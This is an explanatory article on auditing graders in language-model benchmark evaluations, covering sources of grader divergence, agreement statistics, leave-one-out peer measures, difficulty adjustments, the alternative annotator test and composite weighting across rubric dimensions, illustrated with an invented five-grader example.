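# Auditing graders in LLM benchmark evaluations: finding evaluators whose scores diverge from their peers

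## Graders, rubrics and the reasons scores diverge

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for scoring a model's answers. A program can do the scoring when every task has one right answer. Summaries, translations, legal memos and medical advice do not, so the team running the benchmark relies on graders, which are people or models that score the answers. A language model used this way is a model grader, also called an LLM judge or autograder. Graders work from a rubric, a written list of the qualities that count, usually with a description of what each score means. Each quality scored separately, such as accuracy or clarity, is a rubric dimension.

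Some graders' scores differ systematically from everyone else's. An audit looks for these graders by comparing scores on the overlap, meaning the answers that two or more graders have scored. Graders disagreed long before language models existed. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade legal answers, recounts a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The average of all 17 grades had a reliability of .96, where 1 means no grader noise, while a single professor's grade had a reliability of .58.

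### From an answer to a model's score

The team collects answers from each model and assigns them to graders, who score each answer on every dimension. The team then combines each answer's scores into one number and averages those numbers for each model to get the score shown on leaderboards.

A grader can combine scores by taking the mean across dimensions, but many rubrics use weights instead. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for model graders, multiplies each verdict by the weight of its criterion, adds up the results and divides by the total of the positive weights. An answer that meets every criterion and triggers no penalty therefore scores 1. Penalties work as negative weights. For example, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 51 practising lawyers rubrics that awarded points for substance and style and deducted points for invented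 or irrelevant material.

The way answers are assigned to graders can change how models rank. Suppose one grader scores a full point lower than the others, who all agree. If that grader handles a fifth of every model's answers, every model's average drops by 0.2 points and the ranking stays the same. If it handles three fifths of one model's answers and none of a rival's, the first model loses 0.6 points relative to the rival, regardless of the quality of its answers. An erratic grader scores some answers too high and others too low, so its errors partly cancel over thousands of answers but may not over a few dozen.

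In the Autorubric experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash used the same weighted criteria to grade reports that AI research agents had written on 65 questions. Both graders put Google's agent ahead of OpenAI's, but Flash scored both agents higher. Sonnet's averages were 0.692 for Google's agent and 0.620 for OpenAI's, while Flash's were 0.810 and 0.771. If the team had sent OpenAI's reports only to Flash and Google's only to Sonnet, OpenAI's agent would have come out ahead, 0.771 to 0.692.

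If a study assigns outputs to graders carelessly, a lenient grader can receive most of one system's output. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, simulated many evaluations of translation systems using nearly 140,000 scores from professional translators. They measured a ranking's stability by how often a repeat of the study would preserve the direction of every significant difference between systems. For English to German, having one translator score all the systems' versions of a document roughly doubled stability compared with unconstrained assignment.

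Differences between graders may also have changed the ranking of real models in a published case. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed scores that OpenAI had collected for news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources on four dimensions, using scales from 1 to 7. On raw averages, a model named T5 ranked highest if the human-written summaries and a baseline that copied each article's opening sentences are excluded. After the researchers estimated how harshly each rater scored and adjusted for it, two models trained on human feedback ranked above every other source, including the human-written summaries. The researchers fitted their statistical model separately for each source, and some sources had few ratings, so the new ranking is tentative, but it is enough to make the old one doubtful.

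Many of those summaries had scores from only one rater, which is normal because expert time is expensive. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' 242 hours at $48,500. Riley and colleagues found that, on a fixed budget, scoring more documents once each gave a steadier ranking than scoring half as many twice each. But auditors can't use an answer with a single score to compare its grader with others. The lawyers in JudgmentBench drew their tasks from the same set of 30, but they mostly read different versions of each answer, so they rarely scored the same text.

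The choice of grader sometimes has little effect on scores. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of inexpensive models answer 24 exam questions and grade one another's answers. The answer being graded accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the identity of the grader for 0.2%. However, the graders' rubrics included an official answer to each question, which Lin found accounted for nearly all of the rubrics' effect. Most open-ended benchmarks have no comparable answer to give graders.

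### Why graders differ

Some divergence is normal even among experts. Nagl cites a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 correctors graded each script with a model solution but no point scheme. On a scale of 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to score translations from 0 to 100. Two translators scoring the same text differed by 15.9 points on average, and a translator who scored the same text again differed from their own earlier score by 5.9. Clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a scale with described levels reduced the gap between translators to 13.4 points. Some of the original gap therefore came from the instructions, and scrutinizing individual translators would not have removed that part.

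The remaining divergence has several causes, which call for different responses. The most familiar is severity, a grader's stable tendency to score lower than others (its opposite is leniency). Riley and colleagues compared translators who had scored the same material very differently and concluded that they were mostly doing the task correctly, but what one marked as a minor error, another marked as major. Whether severity does harm depends on how the scores are used. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that a grader who favours the top of the scale changes the level of the scores but can leave the ranking of models intact, as long as the grader grades every model equally often. Severity can still change what passes a fixed mark, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of model graders on student essays, puts severity ahead of rank agreement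 wherever absolute scores have consequences.

Other graders avoid the ends of the scale. A grader who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 will look normal on middling answers and diverge on the best and the worst. Strong models lose points and weak ones gain them, so the grader's average may look normal while the differences between models shrink. One of the 15 summary raters had this habit and was also severe, and stood out clearly from the others when Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish plotted the two tendencies together.

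Halo occurs when a grader's overall impression of an answer influences the scores for separate dimensions, as when fluent prose raises the score for accuracy. It is hard to prove from scores alone because good answers tend to be good in several ways. Scores on the four dimensions were closely correlated in the summary data, which is equally consistent with halo and honest grading. Rao and Callison-Burch reduce the risk for model graders by sending each criterion in a separate request, so that the verdict on style is not in the model's context when it judges the facts.

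Careless graders give scores that bear little relation to the answer. Their scores are inconsistent, varying in ways that a constant offset cannot explain. Working conditions are often the cause. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measuring agreement, collects evidence that flat payment per item rewards speed, tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, and long sessions without breaks make scores more variable.

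A careful grader can diverge just as far by misreading the rubric. OpenAI's rubric for summaries capped accuracy at 5 out of 7 if a summary contained anything, however small, that the article did not. A rater who missed that rule would give 6 or 7 to a summary with one trivial addition, and would look lenient, but only on accuracy and only on slightly flawed summaries. A short conversation would fix this. Sometimes there is no single correct reading. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators each wrote a rubric from the same business case and reference solution. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average and differed in length by 3.6, and only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

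Greater expertise can also make a grader's scores diverge. A pharmacist who spots a dangerous dose will give an answer a 1, while four generalists who find it clear and helpful give it a 4. An audit based only on the scores would flag the pharmacist. Riley and colleagues based one of their score adjustments on a similar idea: expert translators rarely mark errors that are not there but miss real ones to varying degrees, so whoever marks more errors is probably rating better. The adjustment brought little or inconsistent benefit in their simulations, so the idea remains unproven for translation. Still, because the outlier may be right, no audit should treat distance from the majority as proof of error, and audits should handle legitimate minority judgments separately.

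Finally, the answer or the task may be ambiguous. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark, physicians decide whether a model's response meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians, who split on 22.5% of cases. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and from noise that the statistical model could not separate from it. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and divided over borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Benchmark designers can supply missing context, but the effect of missing context and ambiguous phrasing accounted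 for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Carelessness is the grader's fault, unless the team set an impossible pace. Halo effects and misreadings of the rubric are faults that training might correct. Severity is a fault only if it departs from the team's standard, which the team may never have stated. An expert who notices more than the other graders has done nothing wrong, and neither has a grader who gives one of two defensible scores to an ambiguous answer.

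### Five graders and five answers

In an invented example that illustrates the later measurements, five graders, A to E, each score the same five answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for clarity. In real benchmarks, graders rarely all score the same answers.

| Grader | Accuracy, answer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Clarity, answer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
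| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

D is strict about accuracy, scoring every answer exactly one point below A's score, so the two graders rank the answers in the same order. E scores accuracy erratically, giving the top score to answer 2 and a 4 to answer 4, which every other grader considers the least accurate of the five. Comparing averages would not reveal this, because E's average accuracy score is the same as A's. On clarity, D and E both match A throughout.

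The table does not show why E differs. E may have rushed, misread the accuracy scale, or been the only one to check the facts.

### What agreement statistics measure

Benchmark papers usually report one figure for how well their graders agree. The simplest is the percentage of answers on which two graders give the same score, and it flatters graders who use few scores. If two graders each give a 4 to nine answers in ten and a 3 to the rest, entirely at random, they will still match 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

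$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two graders match, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each of them uses each score. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. If the two graders above matched on 85% of answers, their kappa would be only about 0.17.

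Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, so it suits scores from 1 to 5 poorly. In the example, D never gives the same accuracy score as A, while E matches A once, on answer 1, so E has the higher plain kappa with A. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. By this measure D has the higher kappa, because D is always one point from A and E is two points away on four of the five answers.

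Krippendorff's alpha extends chance-corrected agreement to any number of graders and allows for missing scores, so it is the usual choice when graders have seen different sets of answers. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The team chooses how to measure the distance between two scores.

All of these figures depend on the spread of scores as well as on the graders. In the summary data, pairs of raters gave identical accuracy scores 68.5% of the time, yet quadratic weighted kappa was only .50. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low kappa to the raters' habit of giving 7s, which leaves little variation in the scores. A high figure doesn't establish that the scores are right either, because two graders who share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, will agree very well.

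The bigger problem for an audit is that an agreement figure for the whole panel doesn't identify which grader diverges. Krippendorff's alpha for the accuracy scores in the table, computed with squared distances, is about 0.30, and it would be the same if B and E swapped rows. In a large panel, an outlying grader may barely change the figure. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians from the HealthBench data, the overall rate of disagreement changed by only 0.06 percentage points. Finding the person or model responsible requires a measure for each grader, such as peer MAE, the average distance between a grader's scores and those of each peer. A team that saw only the 0.30 might well rewrite the accuracy rubric or send all five graders back for training, even though A, B and C differ on only two answers, by a single point.

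## Measuring how far one grader departs from the others

To find which grader is lowering agreement, an auditor compares each grader's scores with those of the other graders who scored the same answers. Any average used in the comparison must exclude the grader's own scores, because including them makes every grader look closer to the others than they are.

The distortion depends on the size of the panel. Suppose $n$ graders score an answer, one of them gives it $x$, and the other $n-1$ give it $m$ on average. The distance between that grader and the average of the whole panel is

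$$x - \frac{x + (n-1)m}{n} = \frac{n-1}{n}(x - m)$$

Including a grader's own score in the mean shrinks the true gap of $x - m$ by a fifth with five graders, by a third with three and by half with two. In the five-grader example, D's accuracy scores are 1.0 below the mean of the other four graders but only 0.8 below the mean of all five. In practice, the number of graders varies between answers, so the graders with the fewest peers per answer would look best. The shrinkage would do little harm if every answer had the same number of graders. Correlations can change even more. E's accuracy scores have a correlation of -0.51 with the mean of the other four graders and -0.28 with the mean of all five.

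The same thing happens when a team settles disagreements and then treats the result as a reference. For *JHealthBench-L*, a version of HealthBench adapted to Japan, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of physicians judge whether model responses met each criterion. The two physicians gave the same verdict 75.6% of the time, and scored 0.756 against each other on balanced F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. After a review group settled the disagreements, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the settled verdicts. Most of that rise is arithmetic, because the verdicts were yes or no and the reviewers had to side with one of the two physicians each time. On average, each physician gains half of the 24.4% of verdicts on which they disagreed, so their average agreement with the reference is about 88% whatever the reviewers decide. The reference is suitable for validating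 an automated grader, which is why Hisada and colleagues built it, but an auditor who used it to judge the two physicians would overrate both.

Leave-one-out comparison avoids the problem. The auditor sets one grader aside, compares it with the others, and repeats this for every grader.

### Five measures of distance

The measures below apply to one rubric dimension at a time. Let $x_{ia}$ be the score that grader $i$ gave answer $a$, let $P_{ia}$ be the set of other graders who scored that answer, and let $N_i$ be the number of comparisons between grader $i$ and a peer. In the example, each grader has five answers and four peers, so $N_i$ is 20.

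The exact mismatch rate is the share of comparisons in which the two scores differ:

$$\text{Mismatch}_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_a \sum_{j \in P_{ia}} \mathbf{1}[x_{ia} \neq x_{ja}]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The rate of gaps above one point changes only the condition:

$$\text{Gap}_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_a \sum_{j \in P_{ia}} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|x_{ia} - x_{ja}| > 1\,\big]$$

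Peer MAE averages the sizes of the differences, and the signed mean difference keeps their direction:

$$\text{MAE}_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_a \sum_{j \in P_{ia}} |x_{ia} - x_{ja}| \qquad \text{Signed}_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_a \sum_{j \in P_{ia}} (x_{ia} - x_{ja})$$

The last measure is the correlation, across answers, between the grader's scores and the mean of the peers' scores:

$$r_i = \operatorname{corr}_a\left(x_{ia},\ \frac{1}{|P_{ia}|}\sum_{j \in P_{ia}} x_{ja}\right)$$

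On the accuracy scores in the example, four of these measures give the following results.

| Grader | Exact mismatch rate | Peer MAE | Signed mean difference | Correlation with peers' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.90 |
| B | 55% | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| C | 65% | 0.90 | +0.50 | 0.94 |
| D | 95% | 1.20 | -1.00 | 0.90 |
| E | 90% | 1.65 | +0.25 | -0.51 |

The mismatch rate ranks D worst because, like plain kappa, it ignores the size of a gap between scores. D matches a peer in only one of its 20 comparisons (with B, on answer 3), and E matches a peer in two. The measure works best for yes-or-no criteria, where every gap is the same size.

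Counting only gaps above one point ignores the small differences that careful graders routinely produce. The method is easy to explain to graders, and on a scale from 1 to 5 it finds disagreements that are usually worth reviewing. But a grader who is always exactly one point too strict can go almost undetected, and the one-point limit means little on a scale from 0 to 100.

Peer MAE uses the size of every gap and puts E clearly last. It is in the rubric's units, so a team can judge whether the distance matters. In the Japanese data, the two physicians' total scores for the same response differed by an average of 0.235 out of a maximum of 1, which is a large gap for a team comparing models on a few cases.

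Peer MAE alone cannot distinguish a strict grader from an erratic one. Adding one point to all of D's accuracy scores would cut D's peer MAE from 1.20 to 0.50. Shifting E's scores to correct their average would leave E's peer MAE at about 1.7. This check is a rough substitute for the statistical models that separate severity from inconsistency.

The signed mean difference shows that D is strict, but it is +0.25 for both E and A because E's high and low scores cancel out. E's +0.25 comes entirely from D's low scores and would be zero if the auditor compared E with A, B and C alone, so it isn't evidence that E is lenient.

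Correlation has the opposite weakness. D's correlation is 0.90, the same as A's, because a constant offset has no effect on it. A grader who avoids the ends of the scale can also have a high correlation. Some researchers want a measure that ignores these differences. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compares model graders with people using Kendall's tau, which depends only on how the two order each pair of answers. The researchers chose it because model graders often use a narrower or shifted part of the scale.

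Like kappa, correlation is low when scores hardly vary. It also tends to be higher for a grader with eight peers than for an equally careful grader with one, because the mean of eight peers' scores contains less noise than one peer's score.

Peer MAE is the best of the five measures for producing a single ranking of graders. The signed difference and the correlation help explain why a grader's peer MAE is high.

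Peer MAE compares the grader with each peer separately, which can give a different result from comparing it with the peers' mean. Suppose two peers give an answer 1 and 5 and the grader gives it 3. The grader matches the peers' mean exactly but is two points from each peer. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) faced the same choice for classifiers, such as programs that detect abusive comments, in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. They recommend scoring a classifier against one human rater at a time and averaging the results, because a majority vote doesn't show whether 60% or 90% of people agreed. They proved that this gives an unbiased estimate of how well the classifier matches a randomly chosen rater.

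The argument is weaker when an objective truth exists and errors on borderline items do as much harm as errors on obvious ones. Resnick and colleagues found no method with a theoretical guarantee for such cases when the truth is unknown. A single rater can rank two classifiers correctly while a panel of three ranks them in the wrong order.

A grader usually shares more answers with some peers than with others, so an auditor has to decide how much weight to give each peer. The formulas above pool all comparisons. If a grader shares 200 answers with one peer and 10 with another, the pooled figure mostly reflects the comparison with the first peer. Averaging within each pair and then across pairs gives the two peers equal weight, but the 10 shared answers then count as much in total as the 200.

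### How one bad grader raises everyone's figures

Leaving out the grader's own scores doesn't remove the effect of bad scores among the peers. A's average distance is 0.2 points from B, 0.2 from C, 1.0 from D and 1.6 from E. More than half of A's peer MAE of 0.75 therefore comes from E, although A's own scores aren't unusual. Without E, peer MAE falls to 0.47 for A, 0.47 for B, 0.60 for C and 1.00 for D.

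Including E also made D look less unusual. D's figure is 1.6 times A's with E on the panel and more than twice A's without E. An auditor who looks only at the results that include E may conclude that the panel has one outlier and several mediocre graders, when it has one erratic grader, one strict grader and three who nearly always agree.

Measuring distance in standard deviations can make an outlier even harder to detect, because an extreme score increases the standard deviation as well as moving the mean. *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016) describes the usual rule for rejecting viewers in video-quality tests, which counts how often a viewer's score is at least two standard deviations from the mean for a video, or about 4.5 when the scores have an unusual distribution. Video tests tend to use large panels, but with only five graders, no score, however extreme,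 can be more than two standard deviations from the mean if both the mean and the standard deviation include that score.

One remedy is to compare each grader with the median of the peers' scores on each answer, because a single extreme score can move a mean a long way but barely moves a median. In the example, the average distance from the peers' median is 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.50 for C, 0.90 for D and 1.50 for E. E's distance is five times A's, compared with 2.2 times under peer MAE. The median offers no advantage when an answer has only three graders, because each grader then has two peers, and the median of two scores is the same as their mean.

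Another remedy is to recalculate the figures without the most divergent graders, most simply by removing the grader with the highest peer MAE and computing the figures again. Once E is removed, D has the highest figure, and removing D as well lowers the figures for A, B and C to between 0.20 and 0.30. The method needs a stopping rule, because some grader will always be furthest from the rest. An auditor can leave graders out of these calculations without removing their scores from the benchmark.

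A gentler method keeps everyone but gives less weight to peers who agree poorly with others. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, defined measures of this kind for crowd workers who label text and images. Leaving out a further weight for the labels themselves, the agreement between worker $i$ and the other workers is

$$\text{Agreement}_i = \frac{\sum_{j,u} s_{iju}\,Q_j\,U_u}{\sum_{j,u} Q_j\,U_u}$$

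Here $s_{iju}$ is the similarity between the labels that workers $i$ and $j$ gave item $u$, $Q_j$ is the quality of worker $j$, and $U_u$ is the clarity of the item. Dumitrache and colleagues calculate a worker's quality by multiplying this agreement by the worker's agreement with the combined labels of everyone else. Quality and clarity depend on each other, so the calculation starts with every value at 1 and repeats until the values stop changing.

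For scores from 1 to 5, an auditor could weight each peer by the inverse of that peer's MAE. In the example, one round of weighting lowers A's figure from 0.75 to 0.58 and B's from 0.70 to 0.57, while E's barely changes, at 1.62. Repeating the calculation gives more weight to whichever group agrees most, so it will make the results worse if that group shares a mistake.

An auditor can also measure how much the panel's agreement changes when one grader is removed. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which evaluates a system for writing literature surveys, recomputes panel agreement with each human left out in turn, then replaces that person with a model grader or with random answers. In the example, Krippendorff's alpha rises from 0.30 to 0.73 when E is removed and falls to 0.24 when D is removed. D scores the answers too low but ranks them correctly, so D's scores add to the panel's agreement about which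 answers are better. An auditor who used only this method would not notice that D is strict.

Comparing every pair of graders before averaging can show whether the peers form groups. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had seven raters, some human and some models, label the same 90 items. One human annotator had a Cohen's kappa of at most 0.17 with every other rater, but agreement between the humans was also only 0.17, so this annotator was not an obvious outlier. Every pair of models agreed more closely than any human did with a model. If models outnumber people on a panel like this, an average over all peers will make the people look deviant, so the auditor should also compute separate averages for human peers and model peers.

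### Graders who receive harder answers

Suppose careful graders differ by 0.3 points on average when an answer is clearly good or bad and by 0.9 points when it is borderline. If two equally careful graders get different batches, one with 80% clear answers and the other with 80% borderline answers, their expected peer MAEs are 0.42 and 0.78. The second grader's MAE is almost twice the first's only because the second batch has more borderline answers.

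Teams often create this situation on purpose by sending the hardest answers to their most experienced graders. The HealthBench physicians' verdicts suggest that the effect can be large. Model graders are affected too. Huynh and colleagues studied them on student essays and instruction-following tests, and found that the models agreed more with people where people agreed more with one another. Random assignment prevents most of the problem, but an auditor often has to work with assignments that someone else has made.

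The simplest adjustment is to compare the grader's disagreement on each answer with the disagreement among the peers on that same answer. Let $d_{ia}$ be the average distance between grader $i$ and the peers on answer $a$, let $e_{ia}$ be the average distance between pairs of those peers, and let $n_i$ be the number of answers. Then

$$\text{Excess}_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_a (d_{ia} - e_{ia})$$

An excess of zero means that the grader is as far from the peers as they are from each other. In the example, the excess is +1.02 for E, +0.27 for D, -0.23 for C, -0.48 for A and -0.57 for B. An ambiguous answer increases both distances, so it no longer counts against the graders who scored it. The adjustment requires at least three graders for each answer, because with two, each grader has only one peer. With exactly three, each answer provides only one pair of peers, so the adjustment needs many answers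 to be reliable.

When few answers have three graders, a statistical model can estimate difficulty using all the scores together. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, developed one for yes-or-no ratings, using ideas from educational testing. The probability that a rater judges an item correctly is

$$\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(\delta(\alpha - \beta)\big)$$

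Here $\alpha$ is the rater's ability, $\beta$ is the item's difficulty, $\delta$ is how sharply the item separates able raters from weak ones, and $\lambda$ is the chance of guessing correctly. The function $\operatorname{logit}^{-1}$ turns any number into a probability. With no guessing and $\delta$ set to 1, a rater with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on items of difficulty 0 and 50% of the time on items of difficulty 2. A low success rate on hard items therefore need not lower the estimate of the rater's ability.

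Han and colleagues tested versions of the model on dental X-rays that five dentists had checked for early decay, and on pairs of sentences that crowd workers had labelled. They simulated new ratings from each fitted version and checked whether the vote counts resembled the real ones. A widely used model that doesn't adjust for differences between items failed this check. The only versions that passed included item difficulty and allowed each rater to have different accuracy on positive and negative items.

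No adjustment fully separates hard answers from bad graders, because both cause disagreement. If two careless graders handle most of one batch, its answers will look hard and the graders' carelessness will seem excusable. Dumitrache and colleagues weight workers and items together to avoid mistaking a poor worker for an ambiguous item, or the reverse. This works only if assignments are mixed enough that each grader overlaps with different peers on different answers.

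### The alternative annotator test

A team considering a model grader also needs to know how much disagreement to tolerate. It can compare the model's disagreement with people to the disagreement among the people themselves. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of opinion change in group deliberation, uses a simple version of this comparison. Four people and a model labelled the stance of 40 statements. For each statement, the researchers left out each person in turn, averaged the other three people's labels, and checked whether the model or the person left out was closer to that average. Of the 160 comparisons, the model was closer in 36, the person was closer in 10, and 114 were ties.

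*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a formal test of whether a model can replace human graders. The test requires at least three people to score the same sample of answers, usually 50 to 100.

The test first leaves out one person, $j$. For each answer, it then measures how closely the model's score and $j$'s score each match the scores of the remaining people. For numerical scores, it measures distance by the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference. For categories, it measures closeness by the share of remaining people who chose the same label.

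The model wins an answer if its score is closer than $j$'s to the remaining people's scores, and $j$ wins if $j$'s score is closer. A tie counts as a win for both. The share of answers the model wins is $\rho^f_j$, and the share $j$ wins is $\rho^h_j$. Suppose E in the example were a model and D the person left out. On answer 1, A, B and C gave 4, 4 and 5, so E's 4 is closer than D's 3. D is closer on the other four answers, so the model's share is 0.2 and D's is 0.8.

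The test then asks whether the model's share is good enough, allowing for the lower cost of using a model. The null hypothesis, which the model has to overturn, is

$$\rho^f_j \leq \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ is how much worse the model may be than the person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more. They use a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between the two sets of wins is too large to be chance. This test requires at least 30 answers, and smaller samples need a different one, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

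Repeating these steps for every person produces several test results, some of which may be significant by chance. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure adjusts for this by limiting the expected share of rejections that are false to 5%. The model's winning rate, $\omega$, is the share of people for whom the test rejects the null hypothesis after this adjustment. The model passes if $\omega$ is at least 0.5. Calderon and colleagues also average $\rho^f_j$ over all the people to compare model graders with one another. This average estimates the chance that a model's score is at least as close to the others as a randomly chosen person's score.

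Comparing the model with each person separately keeps one very weak person from deciding the result. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 70 on an exam while three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people, so its winning rate is 0.33 and it fails.

The test was tried on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one model passed with some form of prompting on every dataset except MT-Bench, in which people choose the better of two chatbot conversations. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features, but models struggled with shape. A team should therefore run the test separately for each rubric dimension.

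The test is less reliable when experts give most items the same score. In SummEval, a set of scored news summaries, experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency with the source article. Mistral 7B also gave mostly 5s and passed on that dimension, although its scores across the dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. The other models gave far fewer 5s. A model that gave every summary a 5 would also pass because of the ties. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to answers with rarer scores.

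The test is also easier to pass when the human graders are poor, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well those graders agree and to use a smaller margin when agreement is low. Even with good graders, the test measures only how close a model's scores are to the group's. Calderon and colleagues proved that, for numerical scores, a model that always gave the mean of the human graders' scores would win every comparison.

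The original test needs people who have scored many of the same answers, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by several of the same researchers, removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws a sample of answers and three human scores for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's score. The model passes if the test can rule out, at the 5% level, that the replacement increases disagreement by more than 10%. Disagreement is measured as 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha. In simulations with 100 answers, the test accepted 88% of models that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

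Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. On an image dataset with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test becomes unreliable when people barely agree. In the simulations, a model answering at random could pass once alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

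In an audit of human graders, the newer test can't identify a person whose scores diverge, because it doesn't account for who gave each score and compares the model with a typical member of the group. The original test compares the model with each person individually. A person who does much worse than the model, when colleagues do not, may be worth a closer look.

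## Weighting disagreement across rubric dimensions

Each grader has a separate peer MAE for every rubric dimension. Combining these figures into one composite makes graders easier to rank, but the auditor has to decide how much each dimension counts. In the five-grader example, peer MAE on clarity is 0.10 for A, D and E and 0.25 for B and C, because only two clarity scores differ from the other graders' scores, B's 3 for answer 2 and C's 5 for answer 3. Peer MAE on accuracy is higher and ranges from 0.70 to 1.65.

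### Gap size and dimension importance

"Weighting" can refer to two choices. One is how much a large gap counts relative to a small one on the same scale. Peer MAE uses absolute distance, while quadratic weighted kappa squares each gap, which gives large gaps more influence. On accuracy, E's disagreement is 1.4 times D's with absolute distance (1.65 against 1.20) but 1.8 times with squared distance (3.35 against 1.90), because more of E's gaps are two points or wider.

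The other choice is how much weight to give each dimension. Squaring the gaps can't set these weights, because it treats a two-point gap on clarity the same as a two-point gap on accuracy.

The size of a disagreement matters most on graded scales, where most disagreements are small. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash score 100 synthetic chatbot conversations against reference labels. On the four graded dimensions, such as helpfulness and naturalness, the model matched the label 38% to 58% of the time but came within one step 85% to 93% of the time. On factual accuracy, a yes-or-no question, it matched 87% of the time. An auditor who counted only mismatches would conclude that the model was much worse on the graded dimensions, although most of its errors there were a single step.

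Mixed scales cause a related problem. A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is off by the full scale, while a one-step error on a 1-to-5 scale is off by only a quarter of it. Autorubric gives every option a value between 0 and 1, and an auditor can do the same before combining dimensions.

### The composite

Let $m_{jd}$ be grader $j$'s peer MAE on dimension $d$, and let $w_d$ be the weight of that dimension. The composite is the weighted average

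$$D_j = \frac{\sum_d w_d\, m_{jd}}{\sum_d w_d}$$

The table gives three versions of it for the example. The last column uses equal weights but first divides each peer MAE by the panel's average for that dimension.

| Grader | Accuracy peer MAE | Clarity peer MAE | Equal weights | Accuracy weighted 3 to 1 | Divided by panel average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.425 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
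| B | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.59 | 1.12 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.74 | 1.21 |
| D | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.650 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| E | 1.65 | 0.10 | 0.875 | 1.26 | 1.11 |

Suppose the team flags any grader whose composite is above 0.9. With equal weights, D scores 0.65 and E scores 0.875, so the team flags neither, even though E's accuracy scores tend to move in the opposite direction from everyone else's. E's near-perfect agreement on clarity offsets almost half of its disagreement on accuracy. With accuracy weighted three to one, D scores about 0.93 and E about 1.26, and the team flags both.

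Switching from equal to three-to-one weights barely changed how unusual D and E look. E's composite rose from 2.06 to 2.15 times A's, and D's from 1.53 to 1.57 times A's. The graders disagree more about accuracy than about clarity, so moving weight to accuracy raised everyone's composite. D and E were exposed because of this general rise while the cut-off stayed at 0.9. A team that changes its weights therefore has to set the cut-off again.

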